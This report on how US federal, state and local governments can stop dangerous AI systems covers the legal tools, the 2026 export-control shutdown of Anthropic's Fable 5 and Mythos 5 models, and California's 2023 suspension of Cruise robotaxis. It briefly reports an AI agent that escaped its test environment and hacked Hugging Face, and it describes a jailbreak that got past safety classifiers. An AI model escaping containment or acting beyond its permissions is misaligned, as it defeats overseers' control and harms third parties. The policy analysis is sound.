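# Federal, state and local authority in responding to dangerous AI systems

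## Who has the power to stop a dangerous AI system in the United States?

In the United States, federal, state and local governments share the job of protecting the public from dangerous products, and no separate arrangement exists for artificial intelligence (AI). The AI systems covered here include chatbots, the software that steers driverless cars, and agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Any of these can become dangerous before or after the public starts using it. *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which an agent running on OpenAI's models got out of its test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Containment means stopping a dangerous system from doing further harm by withdrawing it, restricting it or blocking its use.

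As of the first week of December 2026, the United States had no AI emergency statute that sets out who may order a dangerous AI system off, on what evidence and for how long. Members of Congress have drafted several. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious ones on December 4, each of which would let the federal government block dangerous models. A fourth, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its system, but it was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill excludes structured tests and unreleased models, so it probably would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model. At the end of 2025, the law firm Steptoe's tracker of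 federal AI legislation (2025) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without the subject's consent. The safety accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than Congress in regulating the most capable AI models. Their laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws do not include a power to shut down a model, so anyone who wants to do that has to use a law passed for another purpose, such as controlling weapons exports or preventing false advertising.

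### Detecting the danger, telling the authorities, deciding

A response to a dangerous AI system has five steps: (1) somebody detects the danger and (2) reports it to the authorities, (3) an authority decides what to do, (4) somebody carries out the decision, and (5) an authority eventually lifts it. Federal, state and local governments are strong at different steps.

Dangerous behavior is detected mostly inside AI companies, which hold the records of what their systems do. Outside the companies, the federal government is in the best position to detect it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair business practices. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the FTC can demand confidential business information for an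 industry study without alleging any wrongdoing. State attorneys general can investigate companies that do business with their residents. Cities and counties have little technical capacity, but their police officers and public hospitals may well be the first to see an injury.

States have been most active in requiring AI developers to report incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to report certain critical incidents, in some cases within 24 hours, according to the law firm Manatt in *The Coming AI Preemption War*. Congress has not enacted a similar requirement, but the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.

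Both the federal government and the states can decide to stop a dangerous AI system, but their authority comes from different sources. States hold the police power, a general authority to protect health, safety and welfare, and they delegate part of it to cities and counties. The standard example is *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), in which the Supreme Court upheld a fine on a Cambridge resident who refused vaccination during a smallpox outbreak. Cambridge had required vaccination under a Massachusetts law that let local boards of health do so. The federal government has no general police power. Congress can act only under the powers listed in the Constitution, chiefly the power to regulate interstate and foreign commerce, and a federal agency can do only what Congress has authorized. A state can therefore use its general authority against a new kind of danger, though only within its borders.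 Federal officials can act nationwide if a statute covers the danger.

The federal statutes that might fit an AI product are these:

- Export controls: the Commerce Department can require a license before a company releases controlled technology to foreigners, including foreigners inside the United States.
- Product recalls: separate agencies can order recalls of consumer products, medical devices and vehicles, which may have AI inside them.
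- Consumer protection: the FTC can bring cases over unfair or deceptive practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act.
- Emergency economic powers: after declaring a national emergency, the president can prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or a foreign national.
- The Defense Production Act: the president can direct companies to put national defense orders first and can allocate materials and facilities.
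- Section 606(c) of the Communications Act: in a declared emergency, the president can close certain electronic devices, a category that might include data centers.

The states have fewer, and none was designed around foreign threats:

- Attorney general suits: a state's chief legal officer can sue under the state's consumer protection law and ask a court to stop a practice.
- Licenses: a state agency can suspend a permit for an activity that needs one, such as running driverless cars.
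- Emergency declarations: a governor can declare an emergency and gain temporary powers, which differ from state to state.

The federal government has many powers on paper, but they fit dangerous AI systems poorly. The quickest is the export control letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a license requirement on a company immediately, without the months of public notice and comment that a new regulation usually requires. The department used such a letter in June 2026 to cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models. But export controls require a foreign recipient, and the emergency economic powers require both a foreign party and a threat that arises wholly or largely abroad. If an American company's model were helping Americans harm other Americans, neither law would clearly apply, however urgent the case.

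The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use consumer protection law to act against likely harm before anyone is injured. Some of its settlements have required companies to delete models built from illegally collected data. However, the agency works case by case, and the Institute for Law & AI reports that some commentators have doubts about using consumer law against dangers such as weapons development.

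The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War, and presidents have used it mainly to get goods produced. During the COVID-19 pandemic, federal agencies invoked it to speed up the supply of masks and ventilators. In theory, a president could use the act's allocation power to steer computer chips away from developers that ignore safety conditions, but the institute considers such a use unlikely and notes that no one has used that power since the Cold War ended. Lawfare, a national security law site, has raised a more basic question about whether the act lets the government make a company supply something it does not already produce, or only redirect existing products. Closing data centers under Section 606(c) would be unprecedented, and the courts might well not allow it.

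States generally enforce their own consumer protection statutes alongside Section 5 of the FTC Act, and the FTC regularly cooperates with them, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. A state attorney general who thinks the federal government is moving too slowly can sue under state law without it.

### Carrying out the decision: hosted and open-weight models

How hard it is to carry out a decision to stop a model depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on computers that its provider controls, and people use it over the internet. Its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, stay on the provider's servers, so the provider can switch it off for everyone. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and once people have the files, no one can recall every copy.

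An order to one company is enough to stop a hosted model, because the company's own engineers can shut it off. Shutting it off for only some users is harder. The Commerce Department's June letter covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality and suspended the models for all users. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) described the practical effect as a global kill switch. A state's order would require the company to determine users' locations rather than their nationalities. Ropes & Gray suggests that AI models may be easier to restrict by location than ordinary internet content. If so, a state could cut off its own residents without affecting the rest of the country. If not, or if a company finds restricting access by location too much trouble, the most cautious state's order would in effect apply nationwide.

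An order to shut down an AI system can work only if the system can be shut down. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut a system down if it escapes human control. The AI Kill Switch Act would require them to keep that ability.

No single company can shut down an open-weight model after its release. A government can press websites to remove the files, forbid businesses to build on the model, and prosecute people who misuse it, but copies on private machines will keep running. The government's legal authority is also weaker, because export rules generally exempt software that its maker has already published without restrictions. A ban on publishing weights would face First Amendment objections, and in the 1990s courts struck down export rules that stopped people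 from publishing encryption software. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the case for restricting weights may be stronger than for other code, since weights only instruct a computer and humans cannot read them. No court has settled the question. In practice, the government would need to act before release, but no current statute requires a developer to wait for its decision. Theft of a hosted model's weights creates much the same problem, which is one reason state laws require developers to report it.

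The federal government also has to do its own enforcing, because the anti-commandeering rule bars it from ordering states or their officials to carry out a federal program. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal requirement that local law enforcement officers run background checks on handgun buyers. Teaching American History, an educational site, traces the rule to a 1992 case about radioactive waste, in which the Court held that Congress could not make state legislatures enact policies of its choosing. In a 2018 decision on sports betting, quoted by the National Constitution Center, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the Constitution withholds from Congress "the power to issue orders directly to the States."

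Federal officials would have little need for state and local help with a hosted model, because they need only reach the provider. They would need much more help if containment meant finding thousands of copies of an open-weight model, since most American police officers work for cities, counties and states. Congress could offer money for that help, but there are limits on using federal funds to pressure states. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a threat to take away states' existing Medicaid funds, which pay for health care for people on low incomes, was coercion.

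### Lifting the order, and whose law prevails

Each authority lifts its own order. The Commerce Department withdrew its controls later in June 2026, and Anthropic restored the two models. If a state court had also barred one of them, the federal withdrawal alone would not have ended the state's ban. Whether the ban could survive a conflicting federal decision would depend on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

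Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law the supreme law of the land. In an early example, *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing a bank that Congress had chartered. Federal law can displace state law in several ways, which differ in how explicit Congress must be.

Express preemption, the clearest form of preemption, occurs when a federal statute or regulation states that it overrides state law. For example, Section 253 of the Communications Act lets federal regulators set aside state rules that prevent a company from offering telecommunications service.

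Under field preemption, federal law can override state law without saying so, by regulating a subject so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona provision that made it a state crime to break federal rules on immigrant registration, because Congress had taken over that whole field.

Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or when the state law stands in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), for example, patients sued the makers of a generic drug under state law for not giving a stronger warning. The suits failed because federal law required generic drugs to carry the same label as the brand-name version. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) note in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for Congress, that a conflict can also arise where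 Congress meant to set a maximum level of regulation.

Federal preemption currently offers little help to anyone who wants to override a state's decision about an AI model. Congress has passed no general AI statute, so there is no express preemption clause and no federally occupied field. That leaves conflict preemption, and Ropes & Gray doubts that state AI laws can easily conflict with a federal framework that does not exist. President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws does not fill the gap, because an executive order cannot displace state law on its own. The end of an export control would not clearly give a company permission to sell a model in every state, either. Preemption is also slow, because someone has to raise it in a lawsuit, and companies must keep obeying the state until a court rules.

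If Congress legislates, much of the states' power will depend on whether the federal law sets a floor or a ceiling. A floor lets states adopt stricter rules, and a ceiling prevents them from doing so. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law group, gives the Clean Water Act as its example of a floor, since states may require cleaner water than the federal standard but may not allow dirtier water. Federal law on medical devices comes close to a ceiling, since it bars states from adding to federal requirements unless the Food and Drug Administration grants an exemption. For frontier AI, both approaches have been before Congress in a single year. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred new state obligations on developers in several areas, while a revised outline from November 2026 would keep the more protective state laws.

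Even when Congress has not acted, the Dormant Commerce Clause also limits what states can do. Courts infer this rule from the Constitution's commerce power and use it to strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it unduly. In *Philadelphia v. New Jersey* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down New Jersey's ban on most out-of-state waste because the state's landfills still accepted local waste. A law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike is easier to defend. Courts weigh its burden on commerce against its local benefits, and Manatt observes that they routinely defer to states that can plausibly describe a law as a public safety or consumer protection measure. A state would probably lose if it blocked only models from out-of-state companies, but it would have a respectable argument if it blocked a dangerous model regardless of who made it.

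The Constitution does not mention cities and counties. They are legal creations of their state, which decides how much power they have and can take it back. Some states give cities broad authority over local affairs, while others require specific permission for almost anything. In November 2014, voters in Denton, Texas, banned hydraulic fracturing, a method of drilling for oil and gas, inside the city. Six months later the state passed a law that reserved the power to regulate drilling for itself, and the city council repealed the ban.

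## What happened when Washington forced a leading model offline in June 2026?

In June 2026 the federal government forced a leading AI model off the market for the first time. The model belonged to Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models. On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Claude Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the company gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with extra safeguards. The most important were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking attempts.

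Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were already bad. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by labeling it a supply chain risk, which barred the military and its contractors from using Anthropic's models on Pentagon work. The two sides then disagreed about who could use an earlier version of Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that officials had approved a list of 111 organizations and that Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

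### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable 5 that week and found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model does what its safeguards should prevent. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They urged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

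The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but no detail about the threat. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports conflicting accounts of where Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was. An official said the company had claimed he was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

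At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for all customers worldwide, while its older models kept running.

The shutdown lasted 18 days. Anthropic had technical staff in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On June 26 Lutnick let the company restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, tested the old and new safeguards. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models,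 and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### How an export rule switched off a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security does this through the Export Administration Regulations. The bureau can impose license requirements quickly by sending private letters, which lawyers call "is informed" letters. Commerce had used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but it had never sent one this broad.

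Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a regulation that lets the bureau require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said Commerce had never used the second power before.

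Lutnick demanded a license for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). An individual is a foreign person if they are neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to such a person inside the United States counts as exporting it to their home country. The order therefore covered a French bank in Paris, a Canadian student in Ohio and some of Anthropic's own engineers.

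The order took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violating it. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so to be sure of complying it had to switch the models off for Americans too.

Many lawyers doubt that using a model over the internet is an export at all. The user sends text and gets text back, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. The bureau itself said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown points out that Congress has been considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought the government lacked that power.

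Commerce could reply that access to a model reveals part of its technology through distillation, in which a rival lab puts huge numbers of questions to the model and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with an analogy to the bureau's own rules, which do not treat giving a foreigner the machine-readable version of a program as a deemed export, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. Rozenshtein raised another possible reply, that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they help someone build a cyberweapon. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not single out dangerous answers.

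Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible, but Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground." No court ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once the controls ended, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government can therefore try the same thing again, and the next company to receive a letter will know little more about its legal position than Anthropic did.

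### Was the danger real?

The administration feared that Fable 5 did little to block access to Mythos 5, a stronger model. Fox Business reported that officials said the jailbreak opened up Mythos 5's full hacking abilities, which military intelligence services in China or Russia might then use. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon." He also said that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

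Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. The technique, as Anthropic understood it, amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Two weeks later the company reported that, in its own tests, three less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

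Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outside experts who looked into it agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with it. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organized an open letter against the controls that more than 80 security executives and experts signed. He explained the difference between the two models in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026). Mythos is unusual because it can work for hours through an enormous amount of code and then write complete, working attacks. Amazon had got Fable to find individual flaws and write a short demonstration, and did not claim more.

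Commerce has published nothing to rebut this. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers found both the new safeguards and the original ones extraordinarily strong. On the public evidence, the jailbreak was minor, but that conclusion could change if the government released an assessment showing that it went further.

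The best case for the order rests on what officials knew on Friday, before anyone had run those tests. Anthropic had called its Mythos-class models too dangerous for general release. A credible partner had just got past the barrier around one of them, and several other companies were calling with the same worry. If the barrier had really failed, attackers could have collected more working attacks every hour, and no later order could have taken those back. Writing a public regulation would have taken months. A pause could be reversed, and customers still had Anthropic's older models. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who told Politico that "export controls were a last resort after begging them for hours." Even a severe critic, Mozilla's chief technology officer Raffi Krikorian, conceded in *Mythos and Fable can make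 us all safer* that an export control can buy "friction and time."

This is a good argument for a pause of a few days. It is a much weaker argument for 18 days, since Anthropic's technical staff were meeting officials almost daily from the start and both sides could examine Amazon's report. It also depends on the government having asked the company for a fix and been refused, and the two sides disagree about whether that happened.

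Critics also objected to the process, and that objection holds even if the danger was real. Commerce never published the letter, and the public learned its wording four days later, when Bloomberg obtained a copy. Stamos compared the shutdown with the Federal Aviation Administration's grounding of a Boeing plane, in which Boeing knows which rule it has broken and what it must do to fly again. Anthropic had no written standard to meet. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for one in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what evidence he had relied on, whether other models had faced the same test, what would get the order lifted, and whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies. Kessler later confirmed that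 there had been no interagency review and said that none was required.

Secrecy also made it impossible to rule out a political motive. An official told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos, which would explain why only Anthropic received a letter. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Anthropic itself said officials should be able to block unsafe models under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

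### What states and cities had to do with it

There is no public report that anyone in Washington consulted or warned a state or local authority, though they may have done so privately. The detailed accounts by Axios, Fox Business and Herrera and Nolan describe the calls among Amazon, Anthropic and at least four federal departments and agencies, but mention no governor, state attorney general or mayor. The law did not require federal officials to consult or warn them. Kessler testified that even the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export license applications, do not have to approve an "is informed" letter.

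States were, however, among Anthropic's customers. California's technology department and its Office of Emergency Services were using Claude to find and patch security holes in state software, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (2026). The governor announced the partnership on June 29, while federal restrictions on Anthropic's best products still kept Fable 5 offline. The announcement offered Claude at half price to every state agency, city and county in California and did not mention the shutdown.

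The effect on states was probably small. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few agencies could have depended on it, and the older models still worked. An order covering those older models would have been far more serious. Stamos thought that pulling Opus 4.8, then the strongest of them, would have brought down company systems around the world, because most businesses had not prepared to switch to another provider. In that case, California's emergency office might have learned of the order when its security tools stopped responding.

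### Voluntary testing, with a threat behind it

The administration already had a policy for dangerous models when it sent the letter. President Trump had signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) ten days earlier, on June 2. The order lets developers voluntarily show the government their most capable models before release. The government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14. The order also sets up a clearinghouse where government and industry find and fix software flaws together.

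Early testing might not have prevented the June crisis. Anthropic says it worked on Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch with the government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers. A source close to the company told Axios that officials knew the release date and did not object. The jailbreak still turned up two days after release. Anthropic expects this to happen with every model, since it doubts that any developer can currently make one impossible to jailbreak. A testing program that ends on release day therefore needs an agreed way to handle problems found later.

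Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have started to write a scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easy it is to find. Amazon's discovery would probably have scored low on the first two. The scale is an industry proposal, and the Commerce Department does not have to consult it before sending another letter.

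Companies quickly became more cautious. On the day Lutnick partly relented, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic promised federal testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Kessler told the House committee that other companies would cooperate too because they now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime."

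Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the companies behind the White House accord of September 2026, agreed in December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor." The government is due to set minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. Auditors may well catch weak safeguards sooner. But a voluntary accord can neither create a legal power to withdraw a model nor limit existing powers, which is why several bills in Congress would replace improvised orders with a statute.

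### One decision for the whole world

No state government could have done what Lutnick did. Little more than a day after Jassy called Bessent, a letter signed by one official had cut off a model's users in every country. If the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, this would have been close to ideal containment for a hosted model, but only on Anthropic's servers. That same week the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Lutnick's letter did not affect. Stamos was sure it could do everything that had got Fable 5 withdrawn.

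The decision was fast because few people had to agree to it, but that also left nobody in a position to catch a mistake. If the outside experts are right, defenders everywhere lost a useful tool for more than two weeks over a minor flaw. They included allied governments, many of which were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. A mistaken order from a single state might have cut off only that state's residents, and regulators elsewhere could have looked at the same evidence and left the model on.

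Correcting the order was also up to the department that had issued it. The House members asked for answers by June 26, and Legion's lawsuit was a week old when the controls ended. Direct negotiation got Fable 5 back online, and Anthropic, worth almost a trillion dollars, was able to get engineers to Washington within two days. A small developer with the same complaint might have had its model offline for much longer.

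## What happened when California took Cruise's driverless cars off the road?

Only federal officials took part in the decision that shut down Anthropic's models. In October 2023, all three levels of government had to deal with one AI system after a driverless Cruise car dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. General Motors (GM) mostly owned Cruise, which had run a driverless ride service in the city since September 2021 and had charged for rides since June 2022.

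Each level of government controlled something different. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety nationwide. It can demand crash reports, investigate defects and order recalls, but a company does not generally need its approval to put a car on the road. California requires approval from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car is safe enough for public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in it and charge them. San Francisco ran its streets, buses, police and fire department. Its officers could enforce traffic law, but the city could not require a permit of its own, because cities have only the powers their state allows them.

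### San Francisco's warnings

In December 2022 Cruise asked the CPUC for permission to expand its paid driverless service from part of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. to the whole city at all hours. The city's transportation agencies and the mayor's disability office objected. They had counted 92 incidents since late May in which someone called 911 about a driverless car that had stopped where it should not, most of them involving Cruise cars. Cruise cars had also held up a fire department vehicle on its way to an emergency and run over a fire hose. The city wanted the CPUC to limit the service rather than ban it, by keeping it out of downtown and out of peak hours, letting the fleet grow in steps and publishing more data.

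The CPUC approved the expansion on August 10, 2023, by three votes to one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) gives the reasons. The commissioners found the incidents the city cited worrying but dismissed them as anecdotes. They also rejected the city's calculation that Cruise's cars had far more injury crashes than human drivers, because it covered only six months and roughly 790,000 miles. That was a fair statistical objection, but the city could not produce better figures because Cruise's quarterly data reached the public only in redacted form and the CPUC did not require reports of unplanned stops.

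The commissioners responded to requests for limits on hours, area and fleet size by saying that the DMV was responsible for the cars' technical safety, and the DMV had already approved them for the whole city at all hours. Los Angeles asked for cities to have their own permit powers, and the CPUC refused. The CPUC did have evidence for allowing the expansion. Cruise had reported five collisions under its driverless permit in about a year, none with injuries, and organizations of blind and disabled people supported the expansion.

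Wind Newspaper's *Full autonomous ride-hailing services coming to San Francisco with state PUC's approval* reported that City Attorney David Chiu asked the CPUC to pause its approval six days after the vote. Problems had already begun. That August, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV's only formal options were to suspend or revoke a permit. It took the milder step of getting Cruise to agree to halve its fleet.

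### The collision, and who knew what

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car tried to pull over out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. Police could have impounded the car, but they let Cruise take it away in exchange for a copy of a 14-second video that did not show the dragging.

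More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video in its meetings with officials without explaining what it showed. It met with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV that morning and didn't mention the dragging to any of them. Cruise's internet connection kept failing, so the officials may not have seen the whole video. At 3:30 p.m. the video played properly for the city's transit, police and fire officials. They watched it as many as half a dozen times, and Cruise confirmed that the car had moved with the woman underneath.

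This account comes from an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM and interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024), a law professor, pointed out that its report had almost nothing on GM's role. The California DMV (2023) gave a harsher account in its suspension order, stating that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped and that it learned what happened next from another, unnamed government agency. Quinn Emanuel could not establish which version of the video the DMV had seen. Either way, Cruise admits that nobody from the company explained the dragging to the DMV on October 3.

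NHTSA received the full video that same day, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, although Cruise's written crash reports of October 3 and 11 omitted the dragging. So within a day of the collision, the city's emergency services and the federal regulator both had the crucial evidence, but the DMV, which could take the cars off the road, apparently did not. The DMV asked for complete footage on October 10. Cruise first showed it a different video, which lacked the camera angles that showed the dragging most clearly, and handed over the original on October 13. The CPUC, which had given Cruise two weeks to answer its questions, received the video on October 19.

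### How long each government took

| Date | Days after the collision | Action |
|---|---|---|
| October 5, 2023 | 3 | The CPUC asks Cruise for information |
| October 16, 2023 | 14 | NHTSA opens a defect investigation |
| October 24, 2023 | 22 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits |
| October 27, 2023 | 25 | Cruise tells NHTSA that it is pausing driverless service everywhere |
| November 2, 2023 | 31 | Cruise files a recall of 950 driving systems with NHTSA |
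| December 1, 2023 | 60 | The CPUC orders Cruise to show why it should not face penalties for withholding information |
| September 26, 2024 | 360 | NHTSA and Cruise sign a consent order with a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports |

The table omits San Francisco because the city had no permit to suspend. San Francisco City Attorney Chiu applauded the DMV's suspension and again asked the CPUC to reverse its August decision (*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023).

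The DMV was the first to stop the cars because Cruise needed its permission to run them. Its regulations required it to suspend a permit immediately if necessary for public safety. A letter from a deputy director was enough, without a court order or a finding that the cars were defective. Cruise had 60 days to ask for a hearing, but asking would not pause the suspension. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says the suspension had no end date. Cruise had to show that it had fixed the problem and explain what had caused it and why it had not shared complete data at the start. Local police could impound any car that broke the order. The order also automatically suspended Cruise's authority from the CPUC, which put the August expansion on hold without another vote.

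NHTSA had the video before the DMV did, but its main tool, the recall order, was slower. Before it can order a recall, NHTSA has to investigate, make an initial finding of a defect, and let the manufacturer respond. Cruise filed a recall voluntarily without waiting for this process. The remedy was a software update that would have kept the car still on October 2.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permit because of what the car did after the first impact and because Cruise did not disclose it. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, asked the DMV's director whether it made sense to suspend a permit over an accident that a human driver had started. He had a point, since this was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles, but the suspension did not depend on who caused the first impact. Cruise conceded in its recall report that a car could do the same thing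 again if a pedestrian was lying low in front of it. A regulator that relies on companies to report such faults also has good reason to act when a company leaves one out.

Suspending the permit contained the danger well, with some limits. For 22 days before the suspension, Cruise's cars kept carrying passengers in San Francisco with the same fault, and the DMV had the full video for the last 11 of those days. The order also applied only in California. Cruise's cars in Arizona and Texas stopped because the company decided to pause them. Suspension was also a blunt tool, which may be why the DMV had used it against only one other company, Pony.ai, after a test car hit a road divider in 2021.

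Withdrawing permission also works only where the law requires permission. Companies need no comparable state permit to release a chatbot, so a state that wants to stop one has to begin with a lawsuit or an emergency order. Cruise never got its driverless permits back, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in late 2024.

### New powers for California and its cities

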